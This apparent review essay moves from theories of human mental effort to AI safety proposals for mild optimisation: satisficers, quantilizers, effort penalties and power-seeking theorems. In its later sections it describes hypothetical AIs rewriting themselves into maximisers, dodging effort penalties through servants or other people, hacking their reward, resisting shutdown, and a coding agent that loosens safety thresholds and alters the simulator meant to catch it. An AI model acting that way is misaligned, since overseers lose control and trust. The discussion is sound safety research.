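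*Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, illustrates the theory with daydreaming, which is pleasant and always available. A demanding task has a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it leaves no room to daydream. If the pay for a session is fixed, working compares less favourably with daydreaming as the session goes on, and the person should start to put in less effort. Someone with the easier deck in Kool's experiment could likewise let their mind wander a little while repeating the same judgement.

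Kurzban and colleagues argued against the view that mental work uses up a physical resource, which some psychologists had identified as glucose. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* adds another possibility, that the brain units responsible for controlled thought weaken with overuse, and treats energy, opportunity cost and this kind of fatigue as compatible explanations. Paying people more can't easily distinguish these accounts, because someone with a limited store of energy would also use it where the pay was best. Changing what else people could be doing is a better test. Putting a phone on the desk raises the opportunity cost, so the task should feel harder from the first minute, before the person has used up or worn out anything. If performance still falls when there is nothing else to do or think about, that would favour fatigue, but this condition is hard to arrange because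 people daydream.

Holton and Holton trace the feeling of effort to resisting a signal such as boredom, and they reject this theory's account of that feeling. The rest of the theory could still be right, since people might allocate their attention by opportunity cost even if the feeling had some other source.

### How hard to concentrate

An agent also has to decide how hard to concentrate. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word, such as "green", printed in red, and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, and naming the ink requires control. In their theory, the brain picks a control signal that has an identity (attend to the ink) and an intensity (how strongly), and it picks the signal with the highest value of

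EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over possible outcomes, such as a right or wrong answer. An outcome's value includes the later rewards it makes possible, and the cost rises with intensity. The formula has the same form as the value of computation, with concentration replacing a further step of thought.

Suppose a wrong answer earns nothing, and the signals have these invented costs and success rates.

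| Intensity | Chance of a right answer | Cost | EVC if a right answer earns 10 | EVC if it earns 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Low | 0.80 | 1 | **7** | 23 |
| Medium | 0.92 | 2.5 | 6.7 | **25.1** |
| High | 0.97 | 5 | 4.7 | 24.1 |

At the lower stake, a person who follows the theory concentrates a little and gets one answer in five wrong. The person could do better, and a teacher who wanted every answer right would call this laziness. At the higher stake, the same person concentrates harder, though still not as hard as they can.

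Shenhav and colleagues assign this calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. They cite a study that tested patients before and after surgeons removed tissue from this region. Before the operation, the patients responded faster to a conflicting item if the previous item had also been conflicting, presumably because they had already increased their concentration. After the operation, they no longer showed this effect. This suggests that the region helps to adjust control, but it doesn't show that the region subtracts a cost. Kool and colleagues mention more direct evidence of a cost from brain scans. The nucleus accumbens, an area that receives input from dopamine cells, responded less to a reward when earning it had taken more mental effort.

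The theory assumes that control has a cost but doesn't specify where the cost comes from. Kurzban's opportunity cost is one possible source.

### People who look for hard work

People avoid effort, yet they sometimes seem to prefer the more effortful option, as when they do crosswords or climb mountains. In 2018 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and colleagues named this the effort paradox. If effort counts against an option, people should rarely choose the harder one unless they get something in return.

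Some apparent preferences for effort have other explanations. In Kool's first two experiments, 6 of 67 people strongly favoured the harder option. In the third, the experimenters kept changing the look and position of the options, and none of the 37 participants did. The six had probably liked a particular colour or side of the screen. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that most people preferred the easy task, but some would choose the difficult one, especially as the reward rose. Whether people chose it depended on how much it slowed them down, so for some of those who did, it was probably not much harder.

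Other cases are harder to dismiss. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were largely indifferent between two fairly similar levels of difficulty once it adjusted for each person's skill, and that some consistently chose the harder level. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* models challenge-seekers as a separate type, the opposite of people who avoid demand.

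Kool and colleagues reply that crossword fans, like weightlifters, find effort a drawback but accept it for some other reward, such as a sense of mastery. They recognise that this could make the theory impossible to refute, because a hidden reward could explain any case of people choosing hard work. They answer that the theory still predicts that people will choose the easier option when the other rewards are equal or absent, and their experiments confirmed this. That is a fair defence of the claim that people treat effort as a drawback, but it gives little help in predicting what a particular person will do, because that requires knowing the hidden rewards beforehand.

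### Resource-rational analysis

The same worry applies to a more ambitious programme, which tries to derive people's ways of thinking from the limits they work under. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which mental strategy a person should use, given the strategies a human brain can carry out. Their answer is the strategy h that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(tₕ, ρ, λ)]

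The first term is the expected value of the judgement or decision that the strategy produces. The second is the strategy's opportunity cost, where tₕ is the time it takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and λ is the value of using one unit of those resources elsewhere for one unit of time. Suppose a quick strategy takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 6, a careful one takes 10 seconds and gives a decision worth 9, and each occupies one unit of resources. If the opportunity cost is the product of the three quantities, the careful strategy is better as long as λ is below 3/8. A person may therefore think less carefully when they are busy because λ is higher, without any change in how they feel about thinking.

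Lieder and Griffiths borrow this calculation from the work on bounded optimality, where a similar one was used to choose the best program for a mail sorter. As with the sorter, the agent doesn't perform the calculation itself. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly done it already, leaving people with simple rules that work well enough. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect these rules to be perfect, because the processes that produced them are also limited.

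To build a resource-rational model, a researcher specifies the problem a person faces, assumes a set of mental operations and their costs, derives the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, the researcher may revise the assumed costs and try again. Critics worry about this last step. In one common experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers. They collect more evidence before answering than would maximise their points per second. A modeller could explain away this apparent failure of the theory by assuming that people also dislike being wrong. Similarly, an economist can redescribe a satisficer as a maximiser by assuming suitable search costs.

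Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a method for finding out how people think, and not yet as a claim that people are resource-rational. Individual models can still be tested. In Niv's model, a fourfold increase in R halves the best delay whatever C is, so an experimenter who can measure R doesn't need to know how tiring speed is. The prediction about hunger is weaker, because Niv and colleagues had to guess how much more a hungry rat values food, and so could predict only that it would speed up. Researchers can also measure a cost in one task, as Westbrook and colleagues did with money, and use it to predict behaviour in another. The model explains something if that prediction is right, but only describes the results if it needs a new cost for each task.

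### Effort as a departure from habit

Another approach replaces the list of mental operations with a single measure of cost. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with an agent that has a default, p₀, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't deliberate. Deliberating changes these probabilities to p, and the agent is charged for the size of the change. It chooses p to maximise

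Σ p(x)U(x) − κ Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they move apart. Each unit of divergence lowers the total by κ. Multiplying each default probability by e^(U(x)/κ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the best p.

Suppose a commuter by default takes the usual road 90% of the time and a side road 10%, and the side road's utility is higher by 2. If κ is 1, the commuter should take the side road about 45% of the time. Always taking it would raise expected utility by 1.8, but the penalty for diverging from the default would be 2.3. If κ falls to 0.5, the side road's share rises to 86%. As κ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier paper on the same approach, recovers ordinary utility maximisation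 in this limit.

On this theory, an action takes effort to the extent that it departs from habit. The Stroop task fits well, because people read words by default and have to override that to name the ink color. But the action that takes the least effort need not be short or restful. An agent that habitually writes ten pages would need effort to write only one, so its laziness would consist of keeping to its habit, even when that means doing a lot of work.

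An artificial system has already shown demand avoidance under a penalty like this. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes MDL-C, a network trained with a penalty for departing from its default policy. It was slowest on Stroop items where the ink color and the word conflicted. When it could choose between two versions of the task, it preferred the one with fewer conflicts, as people do. It avoided demand because its designers had included the penalty in its training objective. MDL-C doesn't get hungry or tired, and it has nothing else to do with its time.

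### A language model answering one request

Effort has an opportunity cost only if an agent has a scarce resource and competing uses for it. That opportunity cost affects the agent's behavior only if some process has made the agent sensitive to the scarcity and the competing uses. The rat has limited time, other things to do with it, and a history of evolution and learning in which wasted time meant less food. A language model answering a single question in a chat is in a different situation.

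A language model's most obvious resource is tokens. In the usual design, the network does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation before answering only by generating more tokens. A length limit makes tokens scarce if the response comes near it, which might happen with a request to repair 80 files but not with a question about the capital of Peru.

Rival uses are even harder to find. If the model stops early, it can't save the unused tokens for another conversation. The hardware may go to another customer, but that doesn't improve this customer's answer. In Niv's terms R is zero, and as R approaches zero the best delay grows without limit. An agent with no rival uses and no other reason to stop should continue for as long as more thought improves the answer at all. The exception is a request with several parts and a tight limit on length. Tokens spent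 on one part are then unavailable for the others, so the model faces the same kind of choice as the agent with four hours and two tasks.

That leaves training as a possible explanation. Learning to predict human writing doesn't penalize the model for length, though it could teach the model to imitate people who skip steps to save effort. Later training can include a length penalty, which applies even when the tokens have no other use. Either could produce a model that avoids work when nothing is scarce.

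## Proposals for AI that does only enough, and why they may not last

A coding agent that stops early is a nuisance to someone with 80 files to repair, but some safety researchers have wanted a similar trait in far more capable systems. They worry about maximisers, agents that always choose the plan with the highest expected utility. A maximiser that values paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless goal, could use all the steel it can get. The researchers hope that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, would make its target of ten paperclips and stop.

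### From satisficer to maximiser

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued against this hope. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, it is content when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Now suppose it can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same goal does at least as well in expectation as a satisficer in the same position:

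E[U, given a maximiser of U] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer of U]

A satisficer can reach its target level by rewriting itself into a maximiser. This is easier than pursuing the target directly if the direct plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser would be good enough for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it, since a satisficer has no preference among good-enough options. A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which continuing to act as a satisficer isn't good enough. Sally, a satisficer whose level is nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns down the nine. She would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects 9. Sally can reach her level only by rewriting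 herself as a maximiser or by committing to a whole plan in advance, which would make her behave as a maximiser does.

Cases like Sally's arise only when a satisficer can't quite reach its target level. If the level is easier to reach, the outcome depends on how the agent chooses among good-enough plans, which Armstrong's definition doesn't specify. Simon's satisficer takes the first good-enough plan it finds, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans.

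The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goal is to have exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has them, so it has a reason to keep counting and to gather resources for more counting. Aiming for only a 95% chance of success removes that reason. But the first plan the AI finds might still be the one that makes success as likely as possible.

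An agent's behaviour also depends on what the standard applies to. Another reader of Armstrong's post compared two agents that want nine paperclips. One wants the expected number to be at least nine. It would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The other gets no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth. The gamble is almost worthless to it, so it makes nine paperclips. This second agent behaves more sensibly, but it is a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, and it has the counting problem Bostrom described.

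### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the property these designs lack mild optimisation. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a powerful AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops. Capping the AI's utility doesn't guarantee this, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car still has higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance, and the AI may use up any amount of matter and energy to gain the difference. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits extreme plans as well as mild ones.

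An AI can start maximising without rebuilding itself, because at many points in its planning, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer will accept building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may accept building a maximiser just as readily.

Mildness is different from low impact. An AI penalized for side effects may still work as hard as it can to drive them to zero. If the measure of side effects has a small flaw, an AI working that hard is likely to find it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted both properties, so that the AI gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

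Another proposal is to penalise an AI for the energy or computation it uses, but this limits its impact only when the plans with more impact also take more effort. In the replies to *Laziness in AI*, one reader imagines an AI that values smiles. It could say friendly words to people or wire up everyone's facial muscles. The wiring takes far more energy, so a penalty on each joule favours the friendly words. But an order to sell a huge holding of shares could crash a market, and it takes almost no energy or computation. Conversely, an AI could spend a year of computation on how to paint a car without disturbing the neighbours and change almost nothing.

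The schedule proposed in *Laziness in AI* has a further weakness. Half of the AI's utility depends on avoiding hard work in the first hour, a quarter on avoiding it in the second, and so on, with the share halving each hour. The penalties from the eighth hour onwards add up to only 1/128 of the total. Suppose the AI also has a laborious goal worth 1% of that total. Because this is more than the remaining penalties, the AI can relax for seven hours and then work hard forever. If the schedule restarted every hour, the AI would keep putting the work off, but it would still benefit from a machine that did the work for it.

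### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits optimisation directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of possible plans with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to carry it out. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked plans that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only plans in the base distribution.

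The safety guarantee follows from one fact. Discarding all but a fraction q of the probability can make any remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the base probability of plan a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and c(a) is the harm the plan does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and so Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. If people's own plans do an average of 0.001 units of harm and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 units.

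Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 1 unit of harm while the rest do none. The average harm is 0.001. In the worst case, the harmful plan scores highest, so a maximiser always chooses it. The quantilizer picks at random from the top ten and does 0.1 units of harm on average. If there are instead a million plans and the harmful one does 1,000 units of harm, the base average is still 0.001. The maximiser now does 1,000 units of harm, but the quantilizer picks from the top 10,000 plans and still averages 0.1. The bound doesn't depend on how bad the worst plan is, as long as people would rarely carry it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

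The random choice is essential because it limits the chance of picking any one harmful plan. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that an agent could instead add a plan's score to its resemblance to human behaviour and take the plan with the highest total. It would then be certain to pick that plan, even if the plan had a large hidden harm.

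Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that only roughly matched the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling but was scored on how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each task, Carey trained one program to maximise the score and others to imitate either all the recorded human attempts or only the best-scoring fraction.

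All three maximisers exploited the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved the real aim better than the maximisers in all three tasks. They were clearly better than plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse with the car and pinball. The mathematical guarantee applied only to pinball. The programs had learned from a limited number of human attempts (380 for pinball), so they only approximated true quantilizers. The experiment is good evidence against maximising a flawed score, but it only weakly supports quantilizing over plain imitation.

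### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. A harm of 0.1 may be acceptable if one unit of harm is a dented car, but not if it is the end of civilisation. To use the bound, a designer needs to know how often the base distribution produces disasters, including kinds nobody has seen. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

The bound also assumes that plans can be worse than their scores suggest, but not much better. Suppose half of people's plans have an unscored benefit of 100, and half have an unscored harm of 100. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses 100 every time, even though the average unscored effect is zero and the formula therefore seems to imply no harm. Carey proves that if unscored effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only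 pure imitation has any guarantee. In a companion post, *When to use quantilization*, he suggests that an AI with a fully general task is in this situation, because its actions could have complicated effects far into the future.

Another problem arises if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, because the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 0.1, three steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely, which raises an expected harm of 0.001 to 1. Even small risks add up. A reader of *Laziness in AI* imagines an agent that has a 0.1% chance, at each action, of taking the next of ten steps towards a bomb. It would finish the bomb after about 10,000 actions on average, unless somebody intervened. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids multiplying the factors. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for a related many-step version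 in environments with finitely many states.

The bound that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its usefulness. Suppose a person following the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a plan that cures a certain cancer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. To find the cure half the time, it would need a q of 0.000002 or less, and with a base harm of 0.001, the bound on harm would then be at least 500. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do well fairly often. They may also still tend to seek power, which they were meant to avoid, since *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes them in its theorems.

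Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much optimisation is right. They consider an agent whose fixed goal depends only on outcomes and captures only part of what its designer wants. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and scores higher for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator meant to catch the problem. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what to value. A random or simple policy would be safe, though useless.

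They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information the designer can supply, there is some goal and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The law is encouraging for mild designs because it shows that a useful middle level exists, but it doesn't identify that level. The catastrophe result needs the much stronger assumption that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, although people generalise much better than that.

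Marklund and colleagues limit optimisation by penalising the agent for departing from its default, using the same penalty that Ortega and Braun used for habits. That penalty doesn't cap the probability of any single plan. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance under the default but scores higher than all the others by 20 times the penalty rate, the agent will almost certainly choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

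### The lazy mind and its hard-working servant

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, gives the current version of the argument that lazy AI would not stay harmless. Its example is a person who hates doing any more work than necessary and sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant. This person has every reason to create the servant, because it would do all their work from then on. Someone who doesn't mind work much, and merely does what gets the job done, might find creating the servant about as easy as doing the job. A shorter page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI might "cure" its own laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do so.

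The argument is stronger for an AI that is averse to effort, which gains by delegating, than for a satisficer, which merely has no objection to it. In both cases it depends on delegation taking little effort. Suppose each job takes the AI 12 units of effort and building a servant takes 100. The servant is worth building only if the AI expects at least nine jobs. An AI with one task and no concern for what happens afterwards would do the task itself. Building a mind more capable than its own could also be the hardest job it ever faces, whereas handing work to an existing system may take one message. The effort needed to delegate therefore depends heavily on what other systems are available.

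Checking that a servant has the right goals also takes effort, so a lazy AI that built one might skip the check. This could make the servant more dangerous. Another reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that such a servant could keep gathering resources after its creator was satisfied.

The argument also assumes that the servant's work doesn't count as the AI's own effort. This is true of people, because employers don't get tired when their staff work. For a machine, it depends on how the designer counts effort. Suppose the job takes 12 units of effort, building the servant takes 3, and the designer counts a share s of the servant's 12 units as the AI's own. Delegating then takes 3 + 12s units, which is less than 12 only if s is below 3/4. If all of the servant's work counts, delegating takes 15 units, and the AI does better to do the job itself. A token budget that covers every program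 the AI launches would work roughly like this.

An AI penalised for effort could avoid the penalty by running another AI on somebody else's computers, or by persuading a person to do the work. Yudkowsky wanted the optimising done by anything the AI creates to count against it. It's hard to say what should count as optimising, since even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a target. A designer who penalises the AI for everything it sets in motion has replaced the effort penalty with an impact penalty, and must then define impact.

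MIRI points out that building a maximiser, which may be a good way to satisfice, needn't be a good way to quantilize. If only one in a million human plans involves building a maximiser, at most one in 10,000 of the plans chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so. This protection would be weaker for an AI that imitates machine-learning engineers, because their job is to build optimising systems.

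### Would trained laziness last?

The argument's remaining premise is that laziness learned on ordinary tasks wouldn't stop an AI from building a hard-working successor. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a model to act lazy and could even, at great expense, penalise it across many practice problems for doing more than a task needed. In their supplement, they predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer, reflect on itself and modify itself.

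Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that a drive to push the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than a drive to push it a little, but not too much, without building anything that pushes harder. The second drive takes longer to describe, but training doesn't necessarily favour whatever has the shortest description in English, and a habit of stopping when the task is done could be simple for a network to learn. They also cite the lessons of past research. Much of that research, including Armstrong's and Taylor's, tried to define a mild agent mathematically. Its difficulties show that the right rule is hard to write down, which is weaker evidence about what a trained network would learn. But nobody has trained laziness into a model and shown that it survives a great increase in ability, so Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction remains untested.

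They make a stronger point about people, reporting that those who deny having vast ambitions can change their answer when asked about a genie that reliably grants what they really want, such as an end to malaria. Their wants had seemed modest partly because getting more was difficult. The same is true of the agent that takes into account the effort of looking for offers, whose standard rises from 0.8 to 0.99 as looking gets easier. A more capable AI can do more with the same effort, so laziness that comes only from avoiding effort would weaken as the AI improved, even if it never built a servant. A fixed standard would not weaken this way.

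Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies not to want lazy AI, because tenacious agents are more profitable. They cite OpenAI's o1 as an example of a tenacious agent. Companies have a reason to save computation, but users made Anthropic restore Claude Code's higher effort setting, which fits the prediction. Customers are glad to pay less for the same work, but they are unlikely to choose an AI that gives up.

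### Setting the limit elsewhere

If an agent's motive to do little is so fragile, designers could limit its tasks instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, gets a text and some computing time, and its job ends with the translation. It doesn't need to dislike work, because the people who run it decide how much work it gets. It also has no stream of future jobs that would make having a servant worthwhile. The proposal's weakness is that customers may prefer one agent that manages a whole project and decides for itself what the project needs.

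Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators keep the single agent but change its goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration. In one example, the agent has to buy exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, and buying an eleventh would count as a failure.

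The method is fairly simple when there is only one quantity to control. Suppose the agent should collect five apples on average. It works out the lowest and highest averages it could reach after each possible action. It then picks any action, say one after which it can reach any average from 6 to 9. Those are all above 5, so it also picks a second action to balance the first, after which it can reach any average from 0 to 4. It tosses a coin to choose between the two actions, aiming for 6 after the first or 4 after the second, which gives an average of 5. It then repeats the procedure with the new target. For several quantities, the algorithm uses regions instead of ranges.

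Many policies meet the target, so the agent can choose a careful one. Dima and colleagues suggest that it favour actions close to a default policy, or avoid situations from which it could cause disorder in the world. They also advise against maximising these safety criteria, and recommend choosing partly at random, as a quantilizer does.

This design answers part of the delegation argument. A servant that maximised apples would overshoot the target, so building one would not be a satisfactory plan. But building a very powerful servant that aimed for exactly five would still be satisfactory unless the safety criteria ruled it out. The target is also only an average, so an agent could meet it by tossing a coin to decide whether to collect no apples or ten. A separate preference for low variance would discourage this. The guarantee holds only in a finite world that the agent has modelled correctly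 and where it never returns to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues report promising early experiments with learning agents, but only for a single quantity.

Developers might also keep an AI from wanting too much by satisfying some of its preferences. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that they satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously and the arrangement doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. The leading candidate is a preference for reward itself. An AI with that preference might cause little trouble if its developers promised it a high score.

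### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that a superintelligent AI won't take on any task harder than hacking its own reward function. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. On this view, a paperclip-making AI clever enough to kill everyone could more easily change the number that records how many paperclips it has made. A post titled *The Lebowski Theorem* lists ways to do this, such as bribing a human to edit the AI's source code or using gamma rays to alter its memory.

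Despite its name, this is a conjecture, and it is separate from the delegation argument. It assumes that the AI wants the reward itself, but a trained system may care about something other than its training score, or about nothing in particular. For example, an AI that wants actual paperclips gains nothing by falsifying the count. The conjecture also assumes that hacking the reward is easier than doing the task, which is more plausible when the task is taking over the world than when it is painting a car.

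Even an AI that hacked its reward might still be harmful. If it wanted the high score to last, it would have a reason to seek power so that people couldn't switch it off or correct the score. To stay idle, the AI would have to be satisfied with a score it could reach quickly and not care what happened to the score later.

Developers would also notice an AI that did nothing but raise its own score, and would replace it with one that worked. Replies to the post suggest a subtler version of the rule, in which an AI takes the easiest shortcut that it doesn't recognise as cheating. Successful safety research could also weaken Bach's effect. An AI trained not to tamper with its reward would lose this easy way to get reward, and if its goals were still wrong, it would have to pursue them in the outside world.

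## Power-seeking theorems and the effect of adding costs

Researchers want mild AI largely because they expect capable agents to seek power by default. Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both theses are true, people may be able to predict some of the means a superintelligent AI will use even if they can't predict its final goal.

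Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of goals. But a means can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of Bostrom's thesis, and the implications of their theorems for an effort-averse agent depend on how the theorems treat costs.

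### Taking resources from a region

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest formal models of power-seeking in 2016, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it in detail. The model splits the universe into regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which uses up resources and may yield new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to what happens in each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of acting in a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns at least the resources put in, and sometimes more.

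They prove that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region will still extract them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a charged bit, which ruins it but releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to charge an empty bit. It values charged bits more in some regions than in others. Suppose a charged bit is worth 1 in the region where people live and 3 in the agent's favourite region. The agent then gains 2 by burning one of the people's bits to charge an empty bit in its favourite region.

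Adding a cost to the example, such as energy lost on the way, can change what the agent does. If half the energy is lost, the agent has to burn two bits to charge one, for a net gain of 1. If three quarters is lost, it would have to burn four bits, losing 4 to gain 3, so it leaves them alone. An agent that gave people's bits no value would burn them as long as any energy arrived, unless work had a direct cost greater than the gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognised that their argument depends on whether the gain exceeds the cost. They wrote that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to leave people alone has to argue that what it could take "is not worth the cost of acquiring those resources".

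### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked the more general question of what we can say about an agent's best course of action if we don't know its goal. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

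They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the best policy would collect starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step amount. Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

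The claim about "most" reward functions comes from counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel from 2022, illustrates the count with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can finish the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so going right is best for twice as many assignments as going left. The same is true of any three different values.

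For larger environments, Turner and colleagues look for a branch that contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states of the smaller branch turns it into part of the larger one. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the larger. So of the reward functions that favour one branch over the other, at least half favour the larger. The argument also requires that an agent can't reach either branch later by another route.

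An action that leads to more power can be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to 2/3. With uniform random rewards, going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

### What patience does to a detour

The discount factor γ determines how much a detour matters. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state. If each branch begins with a single state, a random goal is equally likely to favour either branch, however many options lie beyond that first state.

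At the other extreme, γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. For this case, Turner and colleagues prove a broader result that requires less symmetry in the environment. Under most reward functions, the agent does best by heading for the larger set of situations in which it could remain forever. Shutdown is only one such situation, so under most reward functions the agent does best by avoiding it if there are at least two others.

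But a one-time loss doesn't change an agent's average reward over an infinite future. The theorem on shutdown therefore describes agents that would put in any finite amount of effort to reach a slightly better final outcome. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, since trained systems rarely find optimal policies and agents can't observe the whole environment in most real tasks.

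### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting leads it to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, some rearrangement of that setting leads it to the larger set instead. If n distinct rearrangements do this, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

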